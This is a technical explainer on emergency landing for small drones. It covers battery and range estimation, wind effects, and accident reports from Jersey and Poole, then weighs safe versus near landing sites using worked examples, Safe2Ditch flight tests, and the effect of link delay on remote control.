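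An old battery holds less charge than it did when new, but its display can still read 100% after charging. *Machine Learning-Based Battery State-of-health Prediction for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Predictive Maintenance* (2026) treats a battery as worn out when its capacity falls to 80% of the original. If the software still uses the original capacity then, it overestimates the energy in a full battery by a quarter. Only a full discharge measures capacity directly, but full discharges damage the battery. The study therefore ran one after every ten flights and estimated the capacity in between.

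The reserve is charge that the software doesn't count as usable. The 20% limit in the NASA work keeps the battery models away from very low charge, where they become unstable, and protects the battery from heating and early ageing. In an emergency it can make sense to use some of the reserve and accept damage to the battery. But the models' estimates are least reliable at low charge, and the voltage may already be falling steeply.

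The low-battery warning can also be based on minutes of flight left. *Remaining Flying Time Prediction Implementing Battery Prognostics Framework for Electric UAV's*, by Kulkarni, Hogge and Quach, describes a NASA project on small fixed-wing drones in which an alarm went off when the predicted remaining time fell below a threshold. This is more useful than a percentage, since a 30% charge lasts much longer on a lightly loaded drone in still air than on a heavy one in wind.

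### The power needed to hover

A drone hovers by pushing air downwards. In the simplest theory, the rotors act as a flat disc of area A through which air of density ρ flows at speed v. The thrust is 2ρAv² and the power is the thrust times v. In a hover the thrust equals the drone's weight, mg, so v is √(mg ÷ 2ρA). Real motors and propellers waste some of the power, which gives:

P = (mg)^1.5 ÷ (efficiency × √(2 × air density × rotor area))

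A 2 kg quadcopter weighs 19.6 newtons, and four propellers 25 cm across have a total area of 0.196 square metres. At sea level, where air density is about 1.225 kg per cubic metre, the ideal power needed to hover is 125 watts. At 60% efficiency, the battery has to supply about 209 watts. A 90 watt-hour battery with a 20% reserve has 72 usable watt-hours, enough for about 21 minutes of hovering.

Adding another half kilogram raises the power needed to hover to about 292 watts and cuts the hovering time to about 15 minutes. The drone is 25% heavier but loses 28% of its hovering time, because the power needed is proportional to the weight raised to an exponent of 1.5.

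Hover power gives only a first estimate of the power a drone uses while travelling. *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation* (2026) explains that power can fall and then rise again as airspeed increases. One speed therefore uses the least energy per metre. *Mass Scaling Laws for Energy-Optimal Horizontal Multirotor Flight* (2026) finds that this speed grows with the square root of the mass, and that the energy per metre is proportional to the mass. The quadcopter with the extra half kilogram would have to fly about 12% faster to get its best range, and that range would be 20% shorter. Extra weight therefore reduces hovering time proportionally more than it reduces range at the best speed.

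Hogge and colleagues assumed a hovering load throughout. They calculated that more than 90% of the thrust holds the aircraft up, and that ignoring its tilt causes an error of about 5% as long as the tilt is under 20 degrees. The assumption is weaker in strong, gusty wind, when the rotors keep speeding up and slowing down. Franchi, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Power Models for Multirotor Propulsion*, tested a single motor and propeller under such changes. A formula based on rotor speed alone left out the recoverable energy stored in the spinning rotor and the extra energy lost as heat in the motor.

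### From minutes to metres

The reachable region is all the ground the aircraft can reach and land on within its usable flight time, given the wind. A drone with an airspeed of 12 metres per second, in a steady wind of 8 metres per second, covers these distances in one minute:

| Direction of travel | Speed over the ground | Distance in one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Straight upwind | 4 m/s | 240 m |
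| Straight across the wind | 8.9 m/s | about 540 m |
| Straight downwind | 20 m/s | 1,200 m |

In one minute the drone can fly 720 metres through the air in any direction, while the wind carries it 480 metres. The outer edge of the region it can reach is therefore a circle with a radius of 720 metres, centred 480 metres downwind of its starting point. A drone that flies downwind for one minute needs five minutes to get back, so a pilot who turns round at half charge may not have enough left to return.

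If the wind is faster than the drone, the circle drifts downwind faster than it grows. The point directly below the drone and everything upwind of it are then out of reach, however much charge is left.

The software also has to subtract the descent time. In the Poole accident, described below, the drone took 72 seconds to come down from about 90 metres. At 4 metres per second, it could have flown almost 290 metres upwind in that time.

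Wind in a city varies from street to street, which distorts the circle. *GeoWind2Plan* (2026) compares planned routes through city blocks with routes based on the true wind. At 4 metres per second, ignoring the wind raised the energy used per kilometre by an average of 7.5%. At 8 metres per second, the average increase was about 26%, rising to 41% for the least favourable group of wind angles. Planning with the system's wind predictions reduced the average increase at 8 metres per second to about 5%.

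The region a drone can reach has no sharp edge, because the wind and the route are both uncertain. *CVaR-based Flight Energy Risk Assessment for Multirotor UAVs* (2021) maps the risk of running short of energy across part of a city. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases, which matters more for a landing than the average over all flights. Natural corridors between buildings lowered the risk, while dense blocks raised it because the drone had to fly around them. The map changed dramatically when the simulated battery had less usable capacity.

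The range estimate also determines which sites the software considers. The emergency planner by Ten Harmsel and colleagues searches only within the estimated range, which saves computing time. If the estimate is too low, the planner leaves out sites the drone could reach, and if it is too high, the planner may choose a site the drone cannot reach.

### How accurate the predictions are

The most direct test of an energy prediction is to compare it with the energy measured in flight. Healy and Nikolov (2026), in *Quadcopter Mission Energy Prediction Using Machine Learning*, compared nine prediction methods on a representative mission. A simple linear regression fitted to flight data came within 3% of the measured energy and did better than the methods based on aerodynamic simulation. For the 21-minute quadcopter, a 3% error amounts to 37 seconds of flight. In the wind described above, the drone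 would cover about 150 metres upwind or 740 metres downwind in that time.

In *Planning-Compatible Data-Driven Voltage and SoC Prediction From Operational Multirotor Flight Logs*, Arslan, Ersen and Konar (2026) predict the duration, voltage and state of charge for each part of a route from its length, change in height and speed. On flights outside the training data, the average errors were 0.89 seconds, 0.024 volts and 0.16 percentage points. Because the method needs only a proposed route and the battery's present state, software could in principle use it to compare diversions. But the method takes the starting charge as given, so it would have carried the false 100% at Tilbury into every prediction.

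Other methods correct the forecast in flight. *Hybrid offline-online machine learning framework for real-time UAV battery voltage prediction* (Baldo, García Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts with a forecast from similar past flights and reruns the model only when the measurements depart too far from it. This method reduced the average voltage error from 0.181 to 0.087 volts on a public dataset. It suits an emergency better than a fixed forecast does, because a fault can make the rest of the flight unlike any earlier one.

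Models of the battery and aircraft also do well over short periods. *A Modular Energy Aware Framework for Multicopter Modeling* (2025) reports errors below 2% in the change in state of charge after five minutes of flight. An earlier model, from *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters* (Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2021), predicted cell voltage to within 1.3%. *nBMS, a Neuromorphic Battery Management System* (2026) lists published errors between 0.57% and 1.26% for machine-learning estimates of state of charge.

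Predictions from specification sheets are less accurate. Pakdeekong and Yomchinda (2026), in *Development of Prediction Model for Hovering Endurance of Heavy-lifting, Multirotor Drone*, predicted motor current with a typical error of 8.6%, and almost a fifth of their predictions were off by 10% or more. That may be accurate enough for deciding which drone to buy, but it is a poor basis for choosing a landing site at the limit of the drone's remaining range.

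These percentages are not directly comparable, because some measure error in voltage and others measure error in minutes. Most are also averages, and a landing system needs a time it can rely on. If the prediction is ten minutes with a typical error of 30 seconds, planning on nine minutes leaves about a 2% chance of running short, provided the errors follow a bell curve. Errors caused by a loose connector or faulty firmware do not follow that curve, and two accidents with the DJI Matrice 210, a quadcopter with two batteries, show how far a real flight can depart from the prediction.

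### Jersey: 12 minutes on the display

On 20 December 2017, a Matrice 210 took off on a training flight in Jersey with 31 minutes of flight time on its display. The pilot began descending to land with 12 minutes showing. At a height of 84 metres, a low-voltage warning appeared and all four motors stopped, according to the AAIB's *DJI Matrice 210* (2018). The warning cleared after about a second and the motors restarted. The pilot tried to apply full power, but the drone hit a field at "considerable speed". Nobody was hurt.

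The main controller had measured 23.4 volts, enough to keep flying. One battery had discharged normally, from 25.5 to 23.3 volts. The other had shown a steady 22.6 volts throughout the flight while apparently supplying a high current. DJI could not explain those readings, but it knew of a firmware fault that made the system ignore the actual battery level, register it as too low and cut the power. DJI issued an update.

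In Tilbury the batteries were nearly empty, but the display indicated otherwise. In Jersey the voltage was sufficient and the 12 minutes on the display may have been roughly right, but software that treated the battery as empty apparently stopped the motors.

The explanation is less certain than it would be after a full field investigation, because the AAIB relied on the pilot's report form and DJI's analysis. The report says there was not enough time to recover but does not explain why. A drone drops about 5 metres in one second of free fall, which should have left almost 80 metres in which to recover.

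Whatever the exact fault, cutting the motors in the air was the wrong response to a low-battery reading, because a drone with a doubtful battery can at least try to land under power. After the Tilbury crash, DJI added a second estimate of the battery's charge to the flight controller. If the two estimates differ by more than 10% at certain trigger points, the drone returns home or lands.

### Poole: returning to a home out of reach

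On 19 November 2020, police in Poole, on the south coast of England, flew a Matrice 210 towards a target 500 metres downwind. The forecast wind at 120 metres was 10.7 metres per second, a little below the aircraft's limit of 12. One of the two batteries was probably not fully pushed in. The AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022) reconstructs the flight from the recorded data:

| Time after take-off | Event |
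|---|---|
| 0:24 | Battery 1 disconnects, and its displayed charge stays at 97% for the rest of the flight |
| 1:11 | The calculated wind passes the limit, but the display only advises caution |
| 6:37 | The drone is 552 m away and drifting downwind at about 3 m/s, with no input from the pilot |
| 7:00 | Return-to-home engages at 633 m |
| 8:28 | The command link fails at 806 m |
| 10:05 | Automatic landing begins, with battery 2 at 23% |
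| 11:17 | The descent ends and the motors stop |

When battery 1 disconnected, the software's figure for the total charge, which the pilot could not see, fell from 97% to 48%. The drop triggered a limit on pitch, the angle at which the drone leans forward or back. The recorded data suggest a maximum of about 15 degrees instead of the normal 25. A quadcopter has to lean to move against the wind, so the limit reduced its top speed. DJI said the limit was for flight safety, but the user manual did not mention it.

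The pilot noticed that the drone was not coming back and pressed return-to-home several times before it appeared to engage. The drone still came no closer. Following the police emergency procedure, the pilot then selected sport mode, which normally lets the drone pitch more steeply and fly faster. The hidden limit also applied in sport mode, and changing mode cancelled return-to-home. Neither the pilot nor an observer with a second controller could engage return-to-home again.

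By a rough calculation, home was well out of reach. At 6:37 the wind was about 15 metres per second and the drone was drifting backwards at 3, so its airspeed was about 12 at a pitch of 13 degrees. At the full 15 degrees it might have managed 12.5. The wind varied mostly between 11 and 16. Even if it had dropped to 11 and stayed there, the drone would have moved towards home at little more than a metre per second and needed about eight minutes to cover the 633 metres, longer than its one working battery was likely to last.

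When the link failed, the stored response was again to return home. Three minutes passed between the first return-to-home and the start of the landing, while the drone used up charge and moved further away. It came down where the wind had taken it, hit the wall of a house and landed on a first-floor balcony. The balcony was empty, but the AAIB noted that the propellers could have seriously injured anyone standing there.

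The drone already calculated the wind in flight, as the Docklands software did, and had its position and the take-off point. Using these and the drone's reduced top speed, the software could have checked whether it could make any progress towards home and whether the battery would last that long. If either check failed, the remaining charge would have been better used to reach a landing site downwind. The AAIB recommended that DJI tell pilots to land when the wind exceeds the limit, add an audible alert to safety messages and document the pitch limit. It did not recommend a check that home is within reach before return-to-home engages.

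## Choosing between a safer site and a nearer one

With a hazard map and an estimate of usable flight time, the software can list the sites within reach. If the nearest site is poor, flying on can lower the risk of the landing itself but raises the risk of losing power on the way. Designers can use three basic rules to choose:

- A weighted sum gives each site a hazard score and an energy score, multiplies each by a weight, and picks the site with the lowest total.
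- A hard energy limit rules out the sites that the drone cannot reach and picks the least hazardous of the others.
- Lowest expected harm considers what could go wrong on the way to each site and on landing there, multiplies the probability of each outcome by its severity, and picks the site with the lowest total.

Real planners often mix these rules.

### Three sites and one battery

This example is invented. A drone has an estimated usable flight time of 120 seconds, with a standard deviation (typical error) of 20 seconds, and the errors follow a bell curve. If it runs out of power in the air, the fall hurts somebody 30% of the time. All injuries count as equally serious, so the expected harm of a site is simply the chance that somebody gets hurt:

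total risk = chance of running out × 30% + chance of arriving × landing risk

Site B takes 90 seconds to reach and land on, which is 1.5 standard deviations below 120 seconds. On a bell curve, that means a 6.7% chance that the battery runs out first. The total risk for B is 0.067 × 0.30 + 0.933 × 0.01, or 2.9%.

| Site | Time needed | Landing risk | Chance of running out | Total risk | Total risk if the standard deviation is 40 s |
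|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 s | 5% | 0.003% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| B | 90 s | 1% | 6.7% | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| C | 115 s | 0.1% | 40% | 12.1% | 13.6% |

B is the best choice. C is by far the safest place to land, but the drone has a 40% chance of not reaching it. If the standard deviation doubles to 40 seconds, A becomes the best choice, even though the sites and the 120-second estimate have not changed. Software that has only the estimate cannot distinguish between the two cases.

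All three sites pass a hard limit of 120 seconds, and the rule then ignores energy, so 115 seconds counts the same as 40. It therefore picks C, the worst of the three. Taking a 20-second safety margin off the limit helps by excluding C, which leaves B as the least hazardous site, while a 50-second margin leaves only A. A fixed margin can still be wrong. With a standard deviation of 40 seconds, a 20-second margin would pick B when A is safer. The rule also gives no answer if every site lies beyond the limit, so the software needs a fallback, such as landing on the best ground directly below.

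Expected harm gives the right answer in both cases, but only because the example supplies numbers that a real drone would have to estimate. The 30% chance that a fall hurts somebody depends on what is under the route. If the route to C crossed open water, where that chance was only 1%, C's total risk would be 0.5% and it would be the best site. Landing risks are just as hard to estimate. A hazard score of 0.05 means a 5% chance of injury only if somebody has checked the scores against the results of real landings. The bell curve also leaves out faults like those at Tilbury and Jersey.

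A designer can partly allow for this by repeating the calculation with different assumptions. Raising the standard deviation from 20 to 40 seconds increases the risk for A only from 5.0% to 5.6%, but increases the risk for B from 2.9% to 7.6%. If the two values are equally likely, A and B have almost the same average risk, about 5.3%. A cautious designer would then choose A, because its worst case is better.

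### How a weighted sum can pick a lethal site

Suppose the energy score in the same example is the share of the 120 seconds that a site uses, and the hazard score is the landing risk. With equal weights, A scores 0.38, B 0.76 and C 0.96, so A wins with the lowest score. B wins only if hazard counts between about 10 and 23 times as much as energy. But A should win when the standard deviation is 40 seconds, which requires a hazard weight below about 10, so no single weight is right in both cases.

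A further site, D, is a crowded pavement 10 seconds away with a 50% landing risk. With equal weights it scores 0.58, which beats B, so if A were unavailable, the drone would land on the pavement to save 80 seconds of battery. The saved charge is useless once the drone has landed. Energy matters here only because running out could hurt somebody, and the total risk already includes that.

Doubling the hazard weight would correct this choice, but a site 10 seconds away with a 10% landing risk would still rank above B. As with slope in the rescue drone's formula, a separate cut-off for landing risk would be more dependable, though it would need a fallback for when no site passes.

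A published formula shows how far the trade can go. Gomez and la Cour-Harbo (2021), in *Emergency Landing Decision Method for Unmanned Aircraft*, give each site a cost that depends on how urgently the drone has to land. With their standard settings, it is approximately:

cost = 0.66 × e^(−u) × (1 − c)² + 2.06 × e^u × d²

Here u is the urgency, which is zero for a healthy drone, and c is the confidence that the site is safe, from 0 to 1. The distance d is the distance to the site divided by the sum of the distances to all the candidate sites. As urgency rises, the first term shrinks and the second grows, so distance matters more relative to safety. Gomez and la Cour-Harbo set the balance between the terms by listing five pairs of sites that, in their experience, were about equally good.

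At an urgency of 2, the highest value plotted in the paper, a site 49 metres away with zero confidence that it is safe has a cost of 3.75, while one 51 metres away with full confidence has a cost of 3.96. The formula picks the lower cost, so it chooses the unsafe site to save two metres. The paper favours near sites because a drone about to lose control might otherwise fall on ground it has not checked at all. That is a poor reason to reject a safer site two metres farther away, though it would be a good one if the site were 200 metres farther.

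Because d is a share, a site that the drone would never use can also change the result. At an urgency of 0.5, the formula picks a site 40 metres away with 5% confidence over one 60 metres away with full confidence. If the camera then finds a third site 900 metres away, the distance shares of the first two drop to 4% and 6%, and the formula switches to the site at 60 metres. Comparing the flight time to each site with the remaining battery time, both in seconds, would avoid this problem.

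Another planner combines a weighted sum with a range limit. Castagno, Ochoa and Atkins, in *Comprehensive Risk-based Planning for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Rooftop Landing*, built a database of 3,492 possible landing sites in part of Witten, Germany, of which about 70% were buildings. They argue that a flat roof is often empty and can be safer than a street. Within a radius of 200 metres, the planner minimises:

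total = 0.6 × site risk + 0.4 × path risk ÷ 200

Path risk is the length of the route in metres, plus a penalty for flying close to buildings. The average site risk in Witten was 0.57 and the lowest was 0.01. With these weights, an average site directly below the drone ranks above the best site in the database if the best site is more than 168 metres away, even when the battery could easily cover the distance.

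The site risks themselves are judgements about land type, size, population and property. Under the published values, a large playground in an area with no residents scores 0.25, while a flat roof of average size in an area of average population scores about 0.38. The planner would therefore rate the playground as safer at any time of day. Castagno and colleagues expected others to refine the values for land types.

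To save time, the planner ranks all sites by straight-line distance and site risk, then plans full routes for only the best four. It found the site with the lowest total in all 100 random tests, and route planning took about 0.3 seconds on average in the main scenarios. The tests are good evidence that the shortcut works, at least in a town without tall towers, but they did not measure whether the weights lead to safe choices. If no site qualifies, the planner relaxes its site requirements and, as a last resort, widens the search radius, possibly beyond the drone's range.

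Castagno and colleagues also plot the sites on a graph of site risk against path risk. The designer can discard any site that is worse than another on both risks, and needs no weights to do so. The remaining sites form the Pareto front. In the invented example, A, B and C are all on it because each is either safer or nearer than each of the others, so the drone still needs a rule to choose between them.

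### Ground in view or a site on the map

Among tall buildings, the camera may see only a single street, so the drone may need a stored map to find a better site. The planner by Ten Harmsel, Olson and Atkins uses both, in this order:

1. If the sensors show a safe place nearby, the drone lands there.
2. If they do not, and the battery allows it, the drone flies to a safer place on the map.
3. On arrival it checks the ground and the battery again, and either lands or looks for another mapped site.
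4. If the motors are about to stop, it lands on the least dangerous ground in view.

To plan flights to a mapped site, Ten Harmsel and colleagues divided a 3-by-3-kilometre area of Manhattan into cubes two metres wide, up to a height of 192 metres. Each cube has a penalty based on the number of residents, the terrain and the distance to buildings. A computer calculates these penalties before the flight, because combining the data takes more computing power than a small drone has. In flight, the software searches for the route that minimizes the sum of these penalties and the share of remaining energy it would use.

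The method is a weighted sum with hard limits. The search excludes buildings, very bad terrain, and any place with more than one resident per 12.6 square metres (the area of a circle of two-metre radius). The software also rejects any route that needs more energy than the battery holds. These limits prevent the worst trade-offs, such as flying through a densely populated block to save charge.

In five simulated emergencies, planning took 1.3 to 10.9 seconds, during which the drone would have to hover. The routes were 168 to 312 metres long and used 19% to 36% of the remaining energy. In one emergency, the drone started 16 metres above West 68th Street and flew between the buildings to Central Park. In another, it started at Broadway and 103rd Street, climbed over a building and landed on a roof behind it.

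None of these routes came close to the energy limit, so the simulations did not test the planner where that limit matters most. The planner would have accepted a route that used 99% of the estimated energy. The energy model also leaves out wind, although the simulated drone flew at only 2 metres per second. Ten Harmsel and colleagues left it to future work to weigh a poor landing site against the probability of losing power before reaching the ground, as the three-site example does.

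Two features of the map could lead the drone to the wrong place. The map treats all ground below a set cost as equally good for landing, as Castagno and colleagues pointed out. It also gives water a high cost to protect the aircraft. An empty pond may be the safest place for people on the ground, as Sydney Harbour was for the Vivid drones, but the map counts the risk to the aircraft in the same total as the risk to people.

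The population figures come from the census, which records where people live, so they don't include the visitors who fill Central Park on a sunny Saturday. Ten Harmsel and colleagues suggest adding the time of day or mobile-phone activity. The camera provides a final check on arrival, but by then the drone has used battery charge that might have taken it to another site.

In the invented example, suppose A is in view and B is a mapped field out of sight, where the drone would arrive with no charge left to go elsewhere. The landing risk at B is 1% if the field is empty but 20% if it is occupied. If there is a 10% chance that the field is occupied, the total risk for B is 4.7%, slightly below the 5.0% for A. If that chance is above about 12%, the drone should land at A.

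### NASA's Safe2Ditch

Safe2Ditch is a NASA system that takes over a small drone in an emergency and brings it down at a stored site, using a camera to check that the site is clear. Its priorities are people first, then property, then the drone. Petty, Glaab and Glaab, in *Safe2Ditch Steer-to-Clear Development and Flight Testing*, describe five software components:

- The Health Monitor checks parts such as the battery and motors, estimates the time left before the drone loses control, and starts the emergency landing.
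- The Ditch Site Selector removes sites that the drone cannot reach in that time and scores the rest on distance, size and how reliably they are empty. It updates the scores during the approach.
- The Nav/Route Optimizer plans the route and, if the site is occupied, moves the landing point within it.
- Vision Assisted Landing looks for moving objects and calculates their positions on the ground.
- The Intelligent Hub passes data between the other components and the autopilot.

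The site selector therefore applies a hard time limit first, then a weighted sum. To check whether a site is in range, it divides the distance by the drone's cruise speed and compares the result with the time left. An earlier version also stored climb and descent speeds, which can make a large difference. In the 2018 tests, the drone cruised at 10 metres per second but descended at no more than 1.5. Descending from 120 metres would take at least 80 seconds, two-thirds of the battery time in the invented example.

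*Safe2Ditch Autonomous Crash Management System for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Glaab, Glaab and colleagues, 2018) reports 13 flights with a six-rotor drone weighing about 2.5 kilograms. The drone could choose between two landing sites, each a circle 18 metres across. In seven of the flights, a driver steered a radio-controlled car around the preferred site. The car carried a foam board so that it looked about the size of a person from above.

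The drone's camera pointed forward and down at a fixed angle of 45 degrees. The software therefore kept the drone at cruising height until its horizontal distance from the site equalled its height, then brought it down along a 45-degree line to keep the site in view.

In the six flights without the car, the drone never diverted needlessly. It descended to about two metres, where the safety pilot took over and landed it. In the flights with the car, the results depended on the cruising height:

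| Cruising height | Average time to detect the car | Average time to divert to the other site |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.3 s | 11 s |
| 120 m | 1.5 s | 40 s |

The software detected the car quickly but had trouble determining whether it was inside the circle. When the drone is high up, small errors in its measured heading or tilt become large errors in estimated position on the ground. A drone descending at 1.5 metres per second can lose 60 metres of height during a 40-second delay, and it also uses battery charge. One of the flights from 120 metres may have inflated the average, because the driver spent a long time outside the circle. In all the flights with the car, the drone diverted at heights between 103 and 31 metres.

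These flights are good evidence that a small drone can carry the system and divert during a descent. They are weaker evidence about how it chooses a site, because Glaab and colleagues deliberately made one of the two sites much better than the other. The safety pilot started each emergency with a switch, so the Health Monitor did not detect any itself. The component for controlling a damaged drone was only a placeholder.

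The 2019 tests covered a case where the only reachable site is occupied. The team gave the drone one circle with a radius of 9 metres and drove the car around one quarter of it. The software had to commit to a landing point when the drone was 20 metres up, and the correct choice was the quarter opposite the car. The driver then drove out of the circle to avoid a collision.

The software chose correctly in 13 of 19 flights, or 68%. With so few flights, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 85%. In simulations with perfect positions, it had chosen correctly every time. The camera found the car in every real flight, but the calculated position was sometimes wrong, by up to 8 metres at the commit height. Petty and colleagues estimate that a circle this small requires an error below 2 or 3 metres, and that an 8-metre error would require a radius of about 32 metres. A system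 with that error would have to exclude many small urban sites from its database.

The camera software also detects only movement, so it would not count someone asleep on the grass as an occupant. Glaab and colleagues suggest that an audible warning might get people to move, but a person who hears it might run in any direction, including towards the new landing point. *SafeLand* can recognise people who are standing still, which would be a useful addition to the camera software.

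NASA's *Safe2Ditch Technology*, a page for companies interested in the system, describes a finished product that works "without any assistance from a safety pilot or ground station". It presents this as a way to operate fleets without paying a safety pilot for each drone. The 2018 and 2019 flights support parts of that description, mainly that the system can detect moving objects and change its landing site. They did not show the whole system handling a real failure on its own.

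### Coming lower for a better look

Descending reveals small hazards but can put other sites out of reach. *Risk-Averse Lander Site Selection under Altitude-Limited Information* (Patel, Al-Husseini and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a simulated lander on a grid, using a Moon landing as the example.

The lander drops one level at each step and can also move one cell sideways. It can reach 221 cells from ten levels up, 61 from five, and only 13 from two. Its sensor covers a cone below it, and from ten levels up that cone includes about a quarter of the cells in reach. Even inside the cone, the sensor picks up fine detail only when the lander is near the ground.

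Each cell has an expected score, based on what the lander knows so far, and an uncertainty, which represents the detail it cannot see yet. A simple planner heads for the highest expected score. Patel and colleagues subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

cautious score = expected score − (β ÷ 2) × uncertainty²

β sets how cautious the planner is, and the study used a value of 0.5. Suppose one cell has an expected score of 8 and an uncertainty of 5, while another has an expected score of 5 and an uncertainty of 1. Their cautious scores are 1.75 and 4.75, so the lander heads for the second cell. It gives up a possibly excellent site for one that is unlikely to turn out badly. The study also tested a version based on CVaR, the average of the worst cases. Some planners added a bonus for moves that would reveal more about promising cells.

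The comparison of planners used 1,000 simulated maps in which most of the detail appeared late and made a large difference. The simple planner, which headed for the highest expected score, did well on average, with the cautious planners close behind. In the worst 1% of landings, the cautious planners that also had a bonus for gathering information did better. The bonus made the simple planner's worst landings worse, so it helped only in combination with caution.

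Cautious planning did not fully make up for the missing terrain detail. Patel and colleagues compared the cautious planners with a more demanding search that had the true terrain from the start. When the hidden detail was small and appeared early, the best cautious planner scored only about 0.2 points lower on average, on maps whose initial scores ran from −10 to 10. In the hardest case, the gap was 8 points on average and 9 at the 1st percentile of landing scores. The CVaR version also had to be set differently depending on how late the detail appeared, which a designer may not know in advance.

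The simulation leaves out wind and sensor errors, and its scores are not probabilities of injury, so it supports the principle more than any particular setting. It also fits a lander better than a multicopter, which can stop its descent or climb again and so loses options mainly by using up time and battery charge.

The invented example shows when a closer look is worthwhile for a multicopter. Suppose the 5% landing risk at A is an average over two possibilities. There is an 80% chance that the ground is good, with a risk of 1%, and a 20% chance that it hides a hazard, with a risk of 21%. Descending will reveal which is true. If the ground is good, the drone lands. If not, it flies to B with less battery left.

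If the detour takes 5 seconds, the risk at B rises from 2.9% to 4.1%, but the drone goes there only one time in five. The total risk of looking first is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4.1%, or 1.6%, which is lower than the 2.9% risk of flying straight to B. If the detour takes 35 seconds because the drone has to descend a long way and climb back, the risk at B rises to 18% and the total risk of looking first to 4.5%, so the drone should fly straight to B. The two plans are equally risky when the detour takes about 21 seconds.

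Looking first therefore makes sense when what the drone finds could change the decision and it will still have enough charge to act on it. In the original example, waiting slightly more than eight seconds for an operator's approval makes B a worse choice than A.

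## What a delayed link does to the operator's control

The control-loop delay is the time from an event at the aircraft to the effect of the operator's response. For a landing-site approval, it includes the time for the picture to reach the ground, the operator to decide, and the answer to travel back. Latency counts twice, once in each direction, but is often the smaller part of the total.

### Where the time goes

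The control-loop delay has five parts:

control-loop delay = sensing and encoding + downlink + human decision + uplink + execution

When a camera takes 30 pictures a second, the newest picture can be up to 33 milliseconds old before the next arrives. The aircraft then compresses the video, which takes longer if the software holds back several frames to compare them. The downlink carries the video to the operator, who has to notice a problem and choose a response. The uplink carries the command to the flight controller, and the aircraft still needs time to change speed or direction.

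Distance sets a minimum delay for the two link parts. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so a direct link over 10 kilometres adds only 33 microseconds each way, and nearly all the delay comes from the radio and video equipment. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at a height of 35,786 kilometres, so a signal needs at least 239 milliseconds to go up to it and down again. Low-orbit satellites are much closer, but they cross the sky quickly, so the link has to keep switching from one to the next.

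Barua (2026), in *Latency-Constrained UAV Operations over SATCOM*, compiled typical values from earlier publications (SATCOM is short for satellite communication):

| Link | Travel time, one way | Round trip with processing | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G cellular | under 1 ms | 5–20 ms | under 2 ms |
| Low-orbit satellite | 5–20 ms | 25–140 ms | 20–60 ms |
| Geostationary satellite | 240–280 ms | 540–750 ms | not given |

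These figures were not measured in drone flights, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. The 5G figures are probably optimistic for a drone, since Barua describes the lowest 5G latencies as theoretical and notes that interference and switching between masts cause problems at flying height.

Variation in the delay matters as well as the average. When a low-orbit link switches satellites, a message can arrive much later than usual, but the speed of light limits how early it can arrive. Barua therefore models the variation with a lopsided curve that has a long tail of late messages. An extra 60 milliseconds hardly matters for approving a landing site, because a drone at 10 metres per second covers only 60 centimetres in that time, but it matters more for steering. *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Aeronautical Communication Uncertainties* (Pang, Kendall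 and Clarke, 2025) reviews earlier research on remote-controlled robots that found a varying delay harder to work with than a constant one.

The human part is easy to underestimate. Barua allows 250 milliseconds for it and calculates the highest safe speed like this:

highest safe speed = safe distance ÷ (link delay + human response time)

With 30 metres of clear space and a geostationary delay of 0.75 seconds, the formula allows 30 metres per second if the operator reacts in 250 milliseconds, which is about how long a trained pilot takes to react to an expected signal. An operator comparing two fields might need three seconds, which cuts the allowed speed to 8 metres per second. The formula leaves out the distance the drone needs to stop.

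Badly designed controls can add more delay than a satellite link. Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, describes the early control station of the Predator, a US Air Force drone. The flight controls had no effect while the autopilot was on, and the operator had to go through four menus to switch it off, which took about seven seconds on average. That is more than nine times the longest geostationary round trip in the table.

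### Five seconds later

Suppose the video is 1 second old when it reaches the screen, the operator takes 3 seconds to decide, and the command takes 1 second to arrive. Even if the drone responds at once, it is following a command based on a picture that is now 5 seconds old. In those 5 seconds, a drone flying at 10 metres per second moves 50 metres, and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 7 metres.

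The drone's own movement is easier to account for than the pedestrian's. An instruction to land "straight down" would send the drone to different ground because it has moved during the delay, but an instruction with the field's coordinates would still identify the right place. Ground software can also predict where the drone will be when the command arrives and show that position on the screen, but it cannot predict whether the pedestrian will turn round.

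The operator therefore has to look for people well outside the landing site. If the drone needs a clear circle with a radius of 3 metres, nobody should have been within 10 metres of its centre when the camera took the picture, which means checking eleven times the area. This wider margin only covers the time until the command arrives. In a 20-second descent the same pedestrian could walk another 28 metres, so the drone has to make the last check with its own sensors.

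A better link would help, but even with no latency, the operator in this example would still take 3 seconds, during which the drone would fly 30 metres.

A stale command is one based on information that may no longer be true when the command arrives. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* gives an example from the robotaxi company Waymo. A remote operator told a car to turn left after correctly reading the traffic light on the video as yellow, but the light at the junction had already turned red.

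### Why delayed steering overshoots

Steering with a delay tends to make an aircraft swing from side to side. Suppose a drone is to the left of its landing spot and the operator moves it right at 1 metre per second, with a total delay of 2 seconds. The operator reverses the drone when the screen shows it over the spot, but by the time the command takes effect, the drone is 2 metres past it. The same thing happens on the way back, so if the operator keeps correcting this way, the drone will keep swinging 2 metres to either side.

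Slowing down as the drone gets closer helps, but only if the operator is gentle enough. In a simple model, the operator sets the speed in proportion to the error on the screen:

speed = k × visible error

The drone's motion depends on the delay multiplied by k, the commanded speed divided by the distance from the landing spot. Below about 0.37, the drone settles on the landing spot without overshooting. Between 0.37 and 1.57 it overshoots but the swings die away, and above 1.57 they grow. With a delay of 2 seconds, an operator who wants no overshoot has to keep k below about 0.18, so a drone 10 metres off should start back at less than 2 metres per second. If it started back from that distance at 8 metres per second or more, the swings would grow. The model leaves out the time a real drone takes to speed up and slow down, which makes overshooting worse.

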